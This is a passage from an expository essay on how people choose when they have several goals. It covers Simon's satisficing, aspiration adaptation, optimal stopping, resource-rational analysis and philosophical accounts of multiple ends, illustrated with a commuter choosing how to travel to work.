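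If the organism also needs water, it can look for food when it is hungry and water when it is thirsty. Simon (1967), in *Motivational and Emotional Controls of Cognition*, calls this queuing and gives two conditions for it to work. Meeting all the needs must, on average, take only a small part of the time available, and the organism must feel each need early enough to meet it. In the example above, the organism takes about 14 moves on average to find and reach food, and a meal sustains it for 100, so it has plenty of time to look for water. But it must not wait too long to look for food. If it starts with only 50 moves' worth of energy left, its risk of starving is again 1 in 110.

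If an organism is hungry and thirsty at once, it can attend to whichever need is more urgent. If it can store less water than food, thirst may become urgent sooner. Simon concluded in 1956 that such an organism could very probably survive without a utility function, and without working out how much food would make up for a given loss of water.

Urgency is itself a common currency of a limited kind, since the organism has to compare hunger with thirst to decide which comes first. But it only has to compare the two needs at one moment. Joint optimisation requires much more, because the organism would have to add up what each possible path would do for both needs.

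The larger limitation is that the organism's needs are unusually easy to satisfy. Once its stores are full, more food is useless to it, so it has a natural point of having enough, which salary and prestige lack. The example also assumes that food and water are plentiful. If both were so scarce that the organism could not reliably find the two in time, its chance of survival would depend on how it divided its search between them, and dividing it well would amount to trading the risk of starvation against the risk of thirst. The model therefore shows that a creature can manage without weights in a fairly generous environment, but not that real animals lack them.

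### Which requirement is the goal?

The organism also does only one thing at a time. It eats and then drinks, whereas the commuter on her bicycle travels and exercises at once. Simon took up cases like the commuter's in the 1967 paper, in reply to the psychologist Ulric Neisser. Neisser had objected that human activity nearly always serves many motives together, while the computer programs meant to imitate human thought had only one. Simon agreed with this description of people. A speaker who wants to inform an audience may also want to please it, impress it or be loved by it, and adjusts what he does as he watches people's faces.

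Simon answered that a goal is usually a set of criteria. In his example, a hungry gentleman dresses for dinner and uses a knife and fork to eat roast beef that has been cooked and lawfully bought. Simon thought the man's goal could be described equally well as dining in his dinner jacket or as satisfying his hunger. He granted that hunger may be more fundamental in some other sense, but for this dinner to be acceptable, it must meet every criterion. Chess programs of the time already selected moves in a similar way, taking account of the safety of the pieces, control of the centre and the opponent's freedom to move.

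Simon had made the same argument about organisations in 1964, in *On the Concept of Organizational Goal* (reprinted as chapter 12 in later editions of his book *Administrative Behavior*). One of his examples was finding the cheapest diet that contains enough of each nutrient. People naturally call low cost the goal and the nutrients constraints, but they could equally set a limit on cost and treat good nutrition as the goal. Simon thought that a decision-maker in an organisation looks for a course of action that satisfies a whole set of constraints, and that the whole set is best described as the goal.

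Simon saw two reasons why people still single out one constraint as the goal. It may be the one that motivates the decision-maker, or it may guide her search, so that she uses it to think of possible actions and uses the others to test them. A sales manager thinks of ways to win orders and then checks that the factory can fill them. A production manager thinks of ways to run the factory cheaply and then checks that customers will still get their goods on time. The two managers have different "goals", though they may accept much the same list of requirements.

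The choice of which requirement to call the goal is therefore only partly arbitrary. In the commuting example, suppose two commuters both require at least 25 points of speed and 15 of exercise. The bus, the electric bicycle and the ordinary bicycle meet both requirements. The first commuter thinks of exercise as her goal, so the healthiest options come to mind first. She rejects running as too slow and takes the ordinary bicycle. The second thinks of speed as her goal. She rejects the car because it gives her no exercise, and takes the electric bicycle. Their requirements are identical and neither is looking for the best option, but they choose differently because what each calls her goal affects the order in which she considers the options.

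Simon's 1967 paper lists four ways for a person to stop pursuing a goal. She may achieve it completely, achieve it well enough, run out of methods to try, or run out of time, in which case she may take whatever is "best so far". That phrase is clear when she has one purpose, but not always when she has several. The commuter who runs out of time may have found one quick option and one healthy one, neither of which meets both required levels. Unless one option dominates the other, she can't say which is best so far without some way of comparing speed with exercise.

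### Attending to goals in turn

Richard Cyert and James March, who worked with Simon at the Carnegie Institute of Technology, applied these ideas to companies in *A Behavioral Theory of the Firm* (1963). They described a firm as a coalition of people who want different things. In their account, a firm has separate goals for production, inventory, sales, market share and profit. Its managers regard a certain level of each as acceptable and have no formula that combines them.

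Cyert and March argued that managers can tolerate conflicting goals partly because they attend to them at different times. Factory staff want steady production, and customers want their orders filled at once. The firm deals with one demand first and the other later, so nobody has to decide how much steadiness to give up for prompt delivery. Managers usually turn to a goal when the firm fails to reach the level set for it. They then look for a remedy, starting close to the problem and to what the firm already does, and stop when the figure is acceptable again.

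Attending to one goal at a time is like the queue of hunger and thirst, but it is riskier because a remedy for one problem can cause another. Suppose the commuter requires 30 points of speed and 15 of exercise, and she cycles to work. Cycling is too slow, so she starts to drive. A few months later she notices that she is unfit and goes back to the bicycle, which is still too slow. She could alternate like this for years without trying the electric bicycle, which meets both requirements. Constrained satisficing would have led her to it, or to the bus, because it means checking every requirement before accepting an option. Attending to one goal at a time takes less thought, and it works well if the goals seldom conflict or if the firm has enough spare money and stock to cope when they do.

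### Adjusting one level at a time

The German economist Reinhard Selten gave a more exact answer to the question of which level should fall. He and Heinz Sauermann published the first version of aspiration adaptation theory in 1962, and Selten restated it in 1998. In this theory, a person has a level for each purpose and raises or lowers the levels in fixed steps, one purpose at a time. She needs to know the order of urgency of her purposes, which determines what she tries to raise first. She also needs to know which purpose she will give way on when she can't have everything. Selten called this purpose the retreat variable.

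She then follows three rules:

- If no option meets all the levels, she lowers the retreat variable by one step.
- If some option does, she raises the most urgent purpose that she can raise by a step and still find an option that meets every level.
- If she can't raise anything, she stops, and chooses an option that meets the levels she has reached.

Suppose the commuter hopes for 35 points of speed and 20 of exercise, and adjusts each level in steps of five. No option in the table offers both. If speed is her retreat variable, she lowers it to 30, still finds nothing, and lowers it to 25. The ordinary bicycle now qualifies, with 25 for speed and 40 for exercise. Exercise is the more urgent purpose, so she raises her level for it step by step to 40, which the bicycle still meets. She can't raise either level further, so she stops and cycles to work.

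If she would rather compromise on exercise, she lowers that level from 20 to 15, and the bus and the electric bicycle both qualify. No option with enough exercise reaches 40 for speed, and none that reaches 35 for speed offers 20 for exercise, so she stops with two options left because her steps are too large to separate them. With steps of one point, she would lower exercise only to 18 and finish with the electric bicycle.

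She never decides how many points of exercise a point of speed is worth. She only has to rank her purposes by urgency and choose one to give way on, and Selten allowed both the ranking and the choice to change with the levels she has reached. For instance, a commuter might let speed fall to 25 and then prefer to give up some exercise. This makes the theory more realistic but harder to test, because an observer would have to find out her priorities at each set of levels. If her priorities shift often enough, the observer would also find it hard to distinguish her from someone who assigns weights to her purposes.

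The procedure also requires more knowledge than Simon's. To apply the rules, the commuter has to know whether any option meets a given pair of levels, so she must already have looked through the options or have a good idea of what is available. Simon's commuter takes the first satisfactory option, so she doesn't need to know much about the rest.

### Targets that are out of reach

In all these accounts a person who falls short of a level does something about it, such as searching further or lowering the level. Shinriki, Kono and Takahashi (2026), in *Satisficing as competitive Bayesian weighting*, analysed a simple learning rule in which the shortfall directly changes which action looks best. They call it Risk-sensitive Satisficing. The learner repeatedly chooses among several actions, each of which pays off with some unknown probability, and at each turn takes the one with the highest value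 of

I = ρ × (r − S)

Here r is the action's average reward so far, S is the aspiration level, and ρ is the share of all past trials in which the learner chose that action.

Suppose a learner has tried action A 80 times and been rewarded 60 per cent of the time, and action B 20 times and been rewarded 50 per cent of the time. If the target is 40 per cent, A scores 0.8 × 0.2 = 0.16 and B scores 0.2 × 0.1 = 0.02, so the learner stays with A. If the target is 70 per cent, both actions fall short, and A scores 0.8 × (−0.1) = −0.08 while B scores 0.2 × (−0.2) = −0.04. B is now the better choice despite its lower reward rate, because the learner has tried it less often and so its shortfall counts for less.

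The target would make no difference to someone who always took the action with the best average, because subtracting the same S from every average leaves their order unchanged. It matters here because the rule multiplies each difference by that action's share of the trials. When no action has reached the target, the learner explores those it has neglected, and once one has, it tends to stick with what it knows. Shinriki and colleagues compare this to foraging studies, in which animals tend to prefer variable food sources when they expect less food than they need, and reliable ones when they expect enough.

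They also rewrite the rule as an estimate of each action's reward, which mixes the target with the action's record so far. The smaller the share of trials the learner has spent on an action, the closer the estimate is to the target. With a target of 70 per cent, the estimate for B in the example is 66 per cent, well above the 50 per cent it has delivered. If the learner then stops choosing B, the estimate drifts towards the target, even though the learner has forgotten none of the evidence. The rule therefore predicts that people or animals with an ambitious target will come to think better of options they have given up, which researchers could test.

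If the target is higher than any action can deliver, the learner never settles on an action. In simulations, it lost less reward when it adjusted the target in response to evidence, which supports Simon's suggestion that levels should fall when search is hard. But the model has only one kind of reward, and so only one target. To apply it to speed and exercise, someone would have to decide how a shortfall in one combines with a surplus in the other, which again raises the problem of choosing weights.

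### Where the levels come from

Critics of satisficing often object that it does not explain where aspiration levels come from. An observer who may choose the levels after seeing what someone did can explain anything. If a commuter drives to work, the observer can infer that her levels were 50 for speed and 0 for exercise. If she runs, the observer can infer that they were 0 and 55. With suitable levels and a suitable order of search, constrained satisficing can account for any of the five options, including the bus, which the electric bicycle dominates. A weighted sum of the scores is more restrictive. With positive weights, it can account for the car, the ordinary bicycle and running, but not for the bus or the electric bicycle.

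Simon's rule about rising and falling levels helps only a little. He called it "a vague principle" himself, and readers have interpreted it differently. He wrote that the level rises when a person easily finds satisfactory options, so a run of unsatisfactory offers should lead a house seller to lower his price. In Giarlotta and Petralia's retelling, the seller instead raises his price after several offers that come close to it but are still too low.

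Cyert and March proposed a more definite rule, in which the level for a goal in one period is a weighted average of three figures from the period before: the old level, what the firm achieved, and what comparable firms achieved. Suppose the commuter's old level for speed was 30, her journeys scored 38, and her colleagues' journeys scored 34. With weights of 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2, her new level is 15 + 11.4 + 6.8 = 33.2. These weights do not conflict with Simon's premise, since all three figures measure speed and nobody has to compare speed with exercise. A researcher could estimate the weights from a person's earlier choices and make a testable prediction of her next level before she chose.

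The formula still needs a starting level. Some levels come from outside the person, as when an employer sets a start time for work or a doctor recommends an amount of exercise. Others come from the body, like the needs of Simon's organism. A person can learn others only by trying things, since, as Simon put it, an organism "doesn't know how well it likes cheese until it has eaten cheese".

A deeper version of the objection is that people who set levels are making trade-offs without admitting it. A person who knows all five options and insists on 40 points of exercise has in effect chosen the ordinary bicycle or running and given up the faster journeys. To set that level wisely, she would have to consider whether the exercise was worth the lost speed. This is a good argument against the idea that levels remove the need for trade-offs. It is weaker against Simon's description of how people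 choose, because a person who takes her levels from habit, her doctor or her colleagues may never make the comparison, and may end up with a worse journey.

Simon showed how to set a level wisely in one case. A house seller who knew the probabilities of all future offers could calculate the best minimum price to accept, but Simon thought people usually lack that kind of knowledge.

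## Whether satisficing is optimisation with thinking costs included

If a house seller can calculate the best minimum price to accept, stopping at "good enough" may be what an optimiser does when looking further takes time and effort. On this view, the commuter who takes the bus is still optimising, because she behaves as if she had worked out that a better option would not be worth the search.

### The best place to stop searching

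Suppose the commuter wants a second-hand bicycle and visits sellers one at a time. Each bicycle's overall score is equally likely to be anywhere between 0 and 1. Her net result is the score of the bicycle she buys minus c for each visit. She knows all this and can search for as long as she likes.

If the best bicycle so far scores r, another visit helps only if the next one scores more than r, which has a probability of 1 − r. When it does, the improvement is on average (1 − r)/2. Her expected gain from one more visit is therefore (1 − r)²/2. She should continue while this is more than c and stop when it is not, so the best threshold solves

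(1 − r)²/2 = c

If a visit costs 0.02, then (1 − r)² = 0.04 and r = 0.8. She should buy the first bicycle that scores at least 0.8. One in five does, so she makes five visits on average, at a total cost of 0.1. The bicycle she buys scores 0.9 on average, which leaves her with 0.8 after subtracting the cost of the visits. With a threshold of 0.5 she would stop sooner but end up with 0.71, and with a threshold of 0.95 she would need twenty visits and end up with 0.575. If she instead decided in advance how many bicycles to see and then bought the best, her best plan would be six visits, which would leave her with only 0.74.

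An optimiser in this position satisfices. Her aspiration level follows from the calculation, whereas critics say Simon's account does not explain where the level comes from. If a visit cost 0.08, her level would be 0.6, and if it cost only 0.005, the level would be 0.9. In *Satisficing*, a survey of more than sixty years of research, Artinger, Gigerenzer and Jacobs (2022) find that the best rule for a costly search is often a satisficing rule.

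She already knows how good bicycles tend to be, so she learns nothing from a run of poor ones and keeps her level at 0.8. In Simon's account, by contrast, the level falls when satisfactory options are hard to find. An optimiser would also lower her level if she had to learn the range of scores as she searched, because a run of poor bicycles would then be evidence that good ones were rare.

In another well-known version of the problem, the searcher wants the very best option, but she can tell only how each one ranks among those she has seen, and she can't go back to an earlier one. She should let the first 37 per cent go by and then take the first option that is better than all of those. Artinger and colleagues report that she should search for less time if she wants a good option on average rather than the very best.

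### Simon's acceptance price

Simon included a calculation of this kind in the appendix to his 1955 paper. Each day, his house seller sets an acceptance price and takes the highest offer above it. If there is none, he keeps the house and sets a new price the next day. Waiting costs him nothing, so something else must stop him from holding out for ever. Simon suggested that prices might be falling, that the seller might value money less if it came later, or that there might be a last day on which he would accept a price low enough to guarantee a sale.

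If the seller has a deadline, he can work backwards from it. Suppose he receives one offer a day, equally likely to be anywhere between £200,000 and £300,000, and must sell by Thursday. On Thursday he takes whatever he is offered, which is £250,000 on average, so on Wednesday he should refuse anything lower than that. Half of Wednesday's offers are higher, and these average £275,000. If he still has the house on Wednesday morning, he can therefore expect £262,500, and this is his acceptance price for Tuesday. The same reasoning gives about £269,500 for Monday.

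In general, the seller's best acceptance price is the amount he can expect if he refuses today's offer and sets his later prices optimally. The same is true in the bicycle search, where 0.8 is what the commuter can expect, after costs, if she keeps looking.

Simon thought that sellers usually lack the "virtually complete information" about future offers that this calculation requires. He expected them to start with a high price, watch the offers and adjust the price gradually until they received an offer they could accept.

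But Simon did not see satisficing and optimising as simple opposites. He accepted that the way a person adjusts her aspiration level might be rational, and he thought that judging which of two ways of choosing is better usually requires a broader standard that covers both. Resource rationality is one such standard.

### Adding the cost of thinking

The bicycle calculation includes the cost of visits but not of thinking. George Stigler, who made search costs a popular topic in economics in 1961, also left out thinking. Yet thinking takes time that a person could spend on something else, and *Boundedly rational expected utility theory* gives this as the reason people generally satisfice.

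Lieder and Griffiths (2020), in *Resource-rational analysis*, count both kinds of cost. They define the resource-rational procedure, h*, as

h* = the h in H with the highest value of E[u(result)] − E[cost]

H is the set of procedures the person's brain can carry out, and u(result) is the utility of what she ends up with. The cost is the value of whatever else she could have done with the time and attention the procedure takes. E is the expected value, an average weighted by probability. The formula therefore measures how well a procedure works on average in situations of a certain kind, so a good procedure may sometimes lead to a poor choice.

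Suppose the commuter thinks of her five options in random order and values each by its total score. She could score all five and take the best, take the first with a total of at least 55, or take the first that comes to mind without scoring it. The table shows her expected total under each method, after a deduction for thinking.

| Procedure | Scoring an option costs 1 | Costs 2 | Costs 4 |
|---|---|---|---|
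| Score all five | 60.0 | 55.0 | 45.0 |
| Stop at a total of 55 | 57.2 | 55.7 | 52.7 |
| Take the first, unscored | 55.2 | 55.2 | 55.2 |

Each of the three procedures does best in one column. Satisficing does best only in the middle one, because thorough comparison is worthwhile when thinking takes little effort, and no comparison is worthwhile when it takes a lot. A fourth procedure, waiting for a total of 65, would give her 62 in the first column and 59 in the second, but she would have good reason to use it only if she already knew that her best option scored 65.

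Lieder and Griffiths allow for this sort of ignorance in a second version of the formula, which defines the best procedure given what the person has learned or inherited about her surroundings. They say it is too early to know how resource-rational people are, and they regard the idea mainly as a method. A researcher assumes certain mental costs, works out the best procedure, compares it with what people do, and revises the assumptions if the two differ. This freedom to revise is a strength, but it is also a weakness, because a researcher who can choose the cost of thinking after seeing what people do can make any of the three procedures in the table the best, much as one who can choose aspiration levels afterwards can explain any choice.

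### The farm experiment

Prystawski, Mohnert and colleagues (2020), in *Resource-rational models of human goal pursuit*, tested the idea on a task with several targets. Participants had ten rounds to bring five measures of a simulated farm's condition close to target values by changing four inputs, such as nutrients and pesticides. The inputs affected the measures, the measures affected one another, and the screen showed the exact strength of every effect. The score was the square root of d² + 0.01 × A, where d was the final distance from the target and A was the sum of the squared inputs, with lower scores being better.

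The researchers recruited 180 people online and analysed the 111 who passed the attention checks and did not report trouble understanding the task. They compared each person's actions with seven models. The optimal model plans all ten rounds and takes every effect into account. The four resource-rational models plan only one round ahead, ignore or play down effects that are not worth the mental effort of considering, or do both. Of the two baseline models, one moves a few randomly chosen measures towards their targets by random amounts, and the other does nothing.

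| Model | Median score | Participants it fitted best |
|---|---|---|
| Optimal | 4.7 | 0 |
| Limited attention | 94.4 | 35 |
| Limited planning | 126.7 | 33 |
| Both limits, attention all or nothing | 164.6 | 19 |
| Both limits, partial attention | 263.0 | 14 |
| Random adjustments | 459.9 | 5 |
| No action | 514.8 | 5 |

The participants' median score was 116.0, far worse than the optimal model's but far better than the score for doing nothing. A resource-rational model best fitted 101 of the 111 participants. Prystawski and colleagues write that such models best describe more than 97 per cent of people, but the figure in their tables is about 93 per cent.

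Two more specific predictions succeeded. People typically changed two inputs at a time, whereas the optimal model changed all four, and the size of their changes varied much more from round to round than the optimal model's. A third prediction failed. The model with both limits predicted median scores of about 138 from some starting positions and 170 from others, but the actual medians were 117.3 and 116.4.

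These results are strong evidence against unlimited optimisation in this task, but weaker evidence that people balance the value of a result against the cost of thinking. The researchers chose the cost of attention that best fitted each person's actions, rather than measuring it separately. The limited-planning model, which fitted 33 people best, has no cost of thinking, because the researchers simply assumed that people plan one round ahead. None of the seven models had an aspiration level. A satisficing model, in which people stop adjusting the farm once each measure is close enough to its target, might have fitted as well or better.

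### Later tests

Singhi, Mohnert and colleagues (2023), in *Toward a normative theory of (self-)management by goal-setting*, used the limited-planning model to help people with a similar farm. If people look only one round ahead, a well-chosen intermediate target should stop them from neglecting problems that grow slowly. One measure, Crowding, increased by itself each round. The researchers searched by computer for the intermediate target that would most help simulated one-round planners. The best one they found was to bring Crowding to zero and another measure, SpaceWorms, close to four. This raised the simulated planners' average score from 0.069 to 0.696.

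They then ran an experiment with 302 people, and those given the intermediate target did better than those given only the final goal. This is a more demanding test than fitting a model to past choices, because the researchers used the model to design a new target that helped people do better. But the comparison group had no intermediate target, so the result doesn't show that this target was better than another sensible one, or that people look only one round ahead because thinking takes time and effort.

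Prystawski and colleagues describe a 2018 experiment in which Frederick Callaway and others had people explore possible paths, at a cost, before choosing one. A resource-rational model described their behaviour better than the alternatives. *Rational use of cognitive resources in human planning* (Callaway, van Opheusden and colleagues, 2022) later developed a model of how people plan when they cannot consider every possible sequence of actions. Lieder and Griffiths cite contrary findings from simple perceptual judgements, in which people gathered more evidence than the best trade-off between speed and accuracy required.

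### Costs and probabilities that people do not know

*Decision, Inference, and Information* presents utility maximisation under limited resources as an extension of Simon's bounded rationality. Todd and Gigerenzer (2003), in *Bounding rationality to the world*, write that Simon opposed this reading. They object that someone who calculates the best moment to stop must foresee what further search would find, what it would cost and what else she could do with the time. The calculation can therefore demand more of her than ordinary optimisation, in which all the information is free. For example, the commuter looking for a bicycle needed to know the full range of scores and the cost of a visit to arrive at 0.8.

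Todd and Gigerenzer point out that a person can stop searching without estimating any costs or benefits. She might compare two bicycles one feature at a time and choose as soon as a feature favours one of them. Once she has an aspiration level, she can also use it to stop without such estimates.

A related objection is that deciding how much to think itself takes thought. Before comparing her five options, the commuter would have to estimate how much she would gain from the comparison and how long it would take. That estimate also takes time, so she would first have to decide whether it was worth making, and so on without end. Artinger and colleagues attribute this regress argument to the economist John Conlisk.

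The problem arises in a model from *The Value of Non-Instrumental Information in Anxiety*, in which a person can either plan for an event that may not happen or first incur a cost to find out whether it will. Suppose she faces a 30 per cent chance of a bus strike. Planning another route costs 4 and is worth 10 if the strike happens, so planning straight away has an expected value of 0.3 × 10 − 4 = −1. Finding out first costs 1 and lets her plan only if she needs to, which gives 0.3 × (10 − 4) − 1 = 0.8. She should find out first, but she needed a probability, a benefit and two costs to work that out, and the model does not include the cost of estimating them.

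Lieder and Griffiths reply that people do not solve the formula themselves, but use good procedures they already have for most decisions from evolution, childhood development and learning. The commuter may have learned over several years that taking the first quick route with some exercise works well enough, without calculating what a longer search would bring. This ends the regress, because nobody has to decide how much to think about how much to think.

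The reply is more convincing for decisions that people make often and whose results they can see. A commuter travels to work hundreds of times and soon learns whether a route is slow, but most people sell only a few houses and never learn what the next buyer would have offered. Natural selection favours procedures that helped people's ancestors leave descendants, and these may not be the ones that best serve people's own purposes. Lieder and Griffiths accept that adaptation has limits, and that people may need simple rules for choosing among simple rules. That makes it doubtful that the procedures people end up with are the best available.

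There is some direct evidence that people learn which procedure to use. *The Role of Reinforcement Learning in Pragmatic Reasoning Tasks* concerns games in which a listener works out which object a speaker means. Simulated listeners learned from experience which strategies succeeded without too much effort, which could explain why real listeners often avoid the most demanding reasoning. An experiment partly supported this explanation and suggested that people differ in how persistently they look for a better strategy.

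Todd and Gigerenzer also believe that evolution and learning have given people a collection of simple rules, which they call the adaptive toolbox. They could therefore agree with Lieder and Griffiths about which rule the commuter uses and how she acquired it. The two pairs disagree about whether an optimisation formula is a good way to identify and explain such rules. *On the Complexity of Bayesian Signal Processing* (2026) cites the economist Roy Radner's similar distinction between models that add costs to otherwise standard optimisation and models that depart from it more radically.

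### Known and unknown probabilities

Artinger and colleagues argue that whether satisficing is a good idea depends on what a person can know. When she knows every option, every possible result and all the probabilities, and can search without spending time or money, satisficing usually does worse than optimisation, because she may stop before reaching the best option. When searching takes time or money but she knows the probabilities, the best rule may itself be a threshold, as in the bicycle example. When she cannot list everything that might happen, nobody can calculate the best choice, and a simple rule may do better than an elaborate calculation. The same can be true when she knows everything relevant but has too many possibilities to compare. A traveller who wants the shortest route through fifty cities has more than 10⁶² routes to choose from, and can often find a good one by always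 going to the nearest city she has not yet visited.

To explain how a simple rule can win, Artinger and colleagues divide the expected error of a prediction into three parts:

error = bias² + variance + noise

Bias is the error that remains on average because a rule has the wrong form. Variance is the error that comes from estimating the rule's details from a limited sample, and noise is error that no rule could remove. A complicated rule may have less bias but more variance, because it has more details to estimate.

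Suppose the commuter does not know the range of bicycle scores. The first three she sees are unusually poor, scoring 0.1, 0.25 and 0.35, so she guesses that scores run from 0 to 0.5. With that range and a cost of 0.02 a visit, the best threshold is about 0.36. If scores really run from 0 to 1, she can expect only 0.65 after the cost of further visits. A friend who always holds out for 0.7, without calculating anything, can expect 0.78. But a simple rule does well only where it suits the circumstances, and if scores really did stop at 0.5, the friend would search for ever unless she accepted a lower score.

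Artinger and colleagues report that dividing money equally among the available assets performed so well that a standard optimising method would need about 250 years of data to beat it with 25 assets, and about 500 years with 50. They note that this simple rule involves neither search nor an aspiration level, so its success is not evidence that satisficing works. In tests on 63 other data sets, the advantage of simple rules disappeared as the sample grew. The survey also covers field studies of people who do use aspiration levels, including used-car dealers.

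A defender of resource rationality could say that a rule that does well with little data is the best procedure for someone with little data. Artinger and colleagues answer that a person could calculate the best balance between bias and variance only if she knew the process that produces the results, which she does not. Researchers can still test rules against each other on new cases. This can show which rule did better, but not that it was the best possible.

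### One utility for several purposes

All these calculations start with a single number for each result. The number is a price for the seller, an overall score for the bicycle buyer, and a utility, u(result), in the formula for resource rationality. In the farm experiment, the researchers combined the five measures into one distance and told participants to reduce it. None of these examples shows whether a person with several purposes has such a number, or how she arrives at it.

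A person who has a combined utility might still use separate aspiration levels to save effort. Suppose the commuter values her options by their totals, but working out a total takes 4 points of effort per option. Taking the first option that comes to mind is then the best procedure in the earlier table, with 55.2. She can do better if checking an option against levels of 25 for speed and 18 for exercise takes only 1 point. On average she checks two options and ends up with the electric bicycle or the ordinary one, for an expected 60.5 − 2 = 58.5. An observer would see constrained satisficing, but she uses it because it gives a high total for little effort.

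The formula also works for someone who assigns no weights to her purposes. Her utility, u, could be 1 for any result that reaches the required level for every purpose and 0 for any other, as in Simon's own simplification. The resource-rational procedure would then be the one that best balances her chance of finding an acceptable option against the effort of looking. Depending on u, the formula can describe a person who adds her purposes up or one who only wants each to reach a certain level. The effort of thinking can explain why either person stops searching, but not which kind of utility she has.

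## Philosophical accounts of acting for several ends

Both accounts begin with a list of a person's purposes, which she then adds up or checks one at a time. How she combines her purposes depends first on which ones she takes into account. A commuter may want speed, exercise, a low fare, time to read and clean air, but she is unlikely to consider all five every morning.

### Which purposes bear on a decision

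Stephen Ellis (2006) argues in *Multiple objectives* that the usual explanation of action does not show why someone with several ends chooses one action over another. On that explanation, people act to achieve their ends, given what they believe. A commuter drives, for example, because she wants a fast journey and believes that the car is fast. If she had cycled, her wish for exercise and her belief that cycling provides it would have explained her choice just as well. She has both wishes and both beliefs whatever she does, so they do not explain why she drove rather than cycled. We would also need to know which of her ends bore on the decision, and Ellis thinks that philosophers have no account of this.

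One proposal is that a single goal guides each choice. This fits someone who is late for a meeting and takes a taxi without thinking about the fare, but not someone who chooses a bicycle because it is both quick enough and healthy. Another proposal is that several ends jointly determine each choice. This fits the cyclist, but if all her purposes counted equally every day, it would be hard to explain why she drives on Monday and cycles on Tuesday when her options and wants are the same. In *Stephen Ellis*, a research summary on his university's website, Ellis accepts that people sometimes act with one objective in mind and sometimes pursue several at once, so neither proposal covers every choice.

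Ellis's own explanation is that people attend to different objectives in different situations because they see the situations differently. On Monday the commuter has an early meeting and sees the journey as a way to get to work. On Tuesday she has just come from the doctor and sees it as a chance to exercise. Her wishes need not have changed. Sripada also gives attention a role in choice, but in his model it moves at random, whereas Ellis thinks it depends on the person's situation.

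As with aspiration levels, this explanation is useful only if an observer has separate evidence for it, such as which timetables the commuter looked up before she left.

If Ellis is right, it matters for economics, because economists use people's preferences both to predict what they will do and to judge what would make them better off. A preference that reflects only some of a person's objectives is a poor guide to her welfare. For example, someone who watched the commuter only on mornings when she had early meetings would conclude that driving suited her best.

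Ellis separately asks whether a person can form one ranking that takes account of everything she wants. He thinks she can and should, by adding up weighted scores. She finds the weights by comparing differences between options. Suppose the commuter thinks the speed she would gain by switching from the ordinary bicycle to the electric one (13 points) matters exactly as much as the exercise she would lose (22 points). A point of speed is then worth about 1.7 points of exercise. With these weights, the car scores highest, at about 85 against 82 for each bicycle, so she starts to drive.

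Ellis thinks that people learn from experience whether such weights are right, and that bad feelings count against them. If the commuter feels sluggish and dissatisfied after three months of driving, she has probably given exercise too little weight. This partly answers Simon, who thought people had no weights, by describing how they could acquire some. But she may feel bad because she has fallen below the amount of exercise she regards as good enough, in which case she needs a minimum and not a new weight, or because she dislikes traffic.

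### Purposes and welcome side effects

A person may know that an action would serve two of her desires and still do it for only one of them. Suppose the commuter starts cycling because the bus keeps making her late. She would also like to be fitter and knows that cycling will help, but that isn't why she cycles. Exercise is only a welcome side effect of her ride.

The case is awkward for a common view of action, associated with the American philosopher Donald Davidson. On this view, a person's reason for doing something consists of a desire and a belief that the action will help to satisfy it. The commuter has two such pairs. Davidson added that the pair must cause the action, so he could say that only her desire to be on time did so. But it is hard to see why her desire to be fitter would have had no effect, since she was aware of it and it favoured the same action.

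Asking instead whether she would still have cycled without the second benefit does not reliably identify her purposes, because a person may have two desires that are each strong enough to move her and act on only one. The answer also depends on things that seem irrelevant. Suppose driving has an attraction of 10 on some scale, while cycling has 12 for punctuality and 8 for fitness. Fitness alone would not be enough to make her cycle. If her employer then starts charging for parking and the attraction of driving falls to 7, fitness alone would be enough, but it would be odd to conclude that the parking charge gave her ride a new purpose.

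What she plans for and what she does when things go wrong are a better guide. If fitness is one of her purposes, she will probably find out how much she needs to cycle, prefer the hillier of two equally fast roads, and notice after a month whether she is fitter. If it is only a welcome side effect, she will check the traffic and leave in good time, and she may never think of taking the hilly road.

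Suppose her employer lends her an electric bicycle with a motor so strong that she hardly has to pedal. She still arrives on time. If she was cycling only to be punctual, her plan still works, and she has no reason to change her journey, although she may be sorry to lose the exercise. If she was also cycling to get fit, part of her plan has failed, and she will look for a remedy, such as turning off the motor on the hills or going swimming. If the bus becomes reliable instead, the commuter who cycled only to be punctual has lost her reason for cycling. She may decide to continue for the sake of her health, but fitness would then have become a purpose.

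A sceptic could reply that every benefit a person wants and expects adds to her motivation, so the commuter always cycles partly for fitness, whatever she thinks. People are certainly often wrong when they insist that they did not do something for the money. Yet we rely on the distinction. A patient wants a surgeon who recommends an operation because it will help, not because of the fee, but she does not need the surgeon to be indifferent to money or unaware of what the operation pays.

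A weighted total has no obvious way to distinguish purposes from side effects. If the commuter values exercise, it adds to the score of cycling whether or not she cycles in order to get it. A defender of joint optimisation could say that the total determines which option she chooses, and her purposes determine what she monitors afterwards. The distinction is easier to draw if she sets a separate minimum for each purpose. She sets none for a side effect, so losing it never makes an option unacceptable to her.

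### Satisficing on one goal for the sake of others

How far a person should pursue one goal also depends on her other goals. In *Rationality within Reason*, David Schmidtz (1992) uses this to explain when satisficing is rational. He distinguishes a local optimum, the best result for one part of a person's life, from a global optimum, the best result for her life as a whole. Someone who wants a new house also has a job, children and friends, and viewing houses every weekend leaves less time for them. If she insisted on the best possible house, the rest of her life would suffer.

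A house buyer can limit her search by allowing herself a month and then taking the best house she has seen, or by satisficing, which means stopping when she finds a satisfactory one. If she finds a satisfactory house in the first week, satisficing leaves her three more weeks for other things. Schmidtz thinks people combine and revise these rules. A buyer who finds a satisfactory house within five minutes may decide that she set her standard too low, and one who meant to look for a month may be so disappointed after two weeks that she takes the next tolerable house.

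Schmidtz suspects that a standard works better than a time limit when people know exactly what they want. He reports that Jay Rosenberg listed desirable features before looking for a house and resolved to buy the first one that had at least 85 per cent of them. The first house he saw scored exactly that, and he bought it. Like the commuter who stopped at a total of 50, Rosenberg set one level for a combined score rather than a separate requirement for each feature, so a garage could make up for a missing garden. Schmidtz's argument therefore explains why a person with many goals should stop looking, but not why she should judge the purposes of a single choice separately.

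Schmidtz makes satisficing part of a larger optimisation. In his view, a person who satisfices gives up the chance of something better, so she needs a reason, and the reason must come from the rest of her life. If she receives offers of $200,000 and $210,000 for her house at the same time and prefers the larger, she can't justify taking the smaller by saying that it is satisfactory, because the larger is satisfactory too. He disagrees with the philosopher Michael Slote, who thought it could be rational to choose the worse option.

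Like Todd and Gigerenzer, Schmidtz thinks that satisficers can stop searching without estimating what they would gain or lose by continuing, and that people often know too little to make such an estimate.

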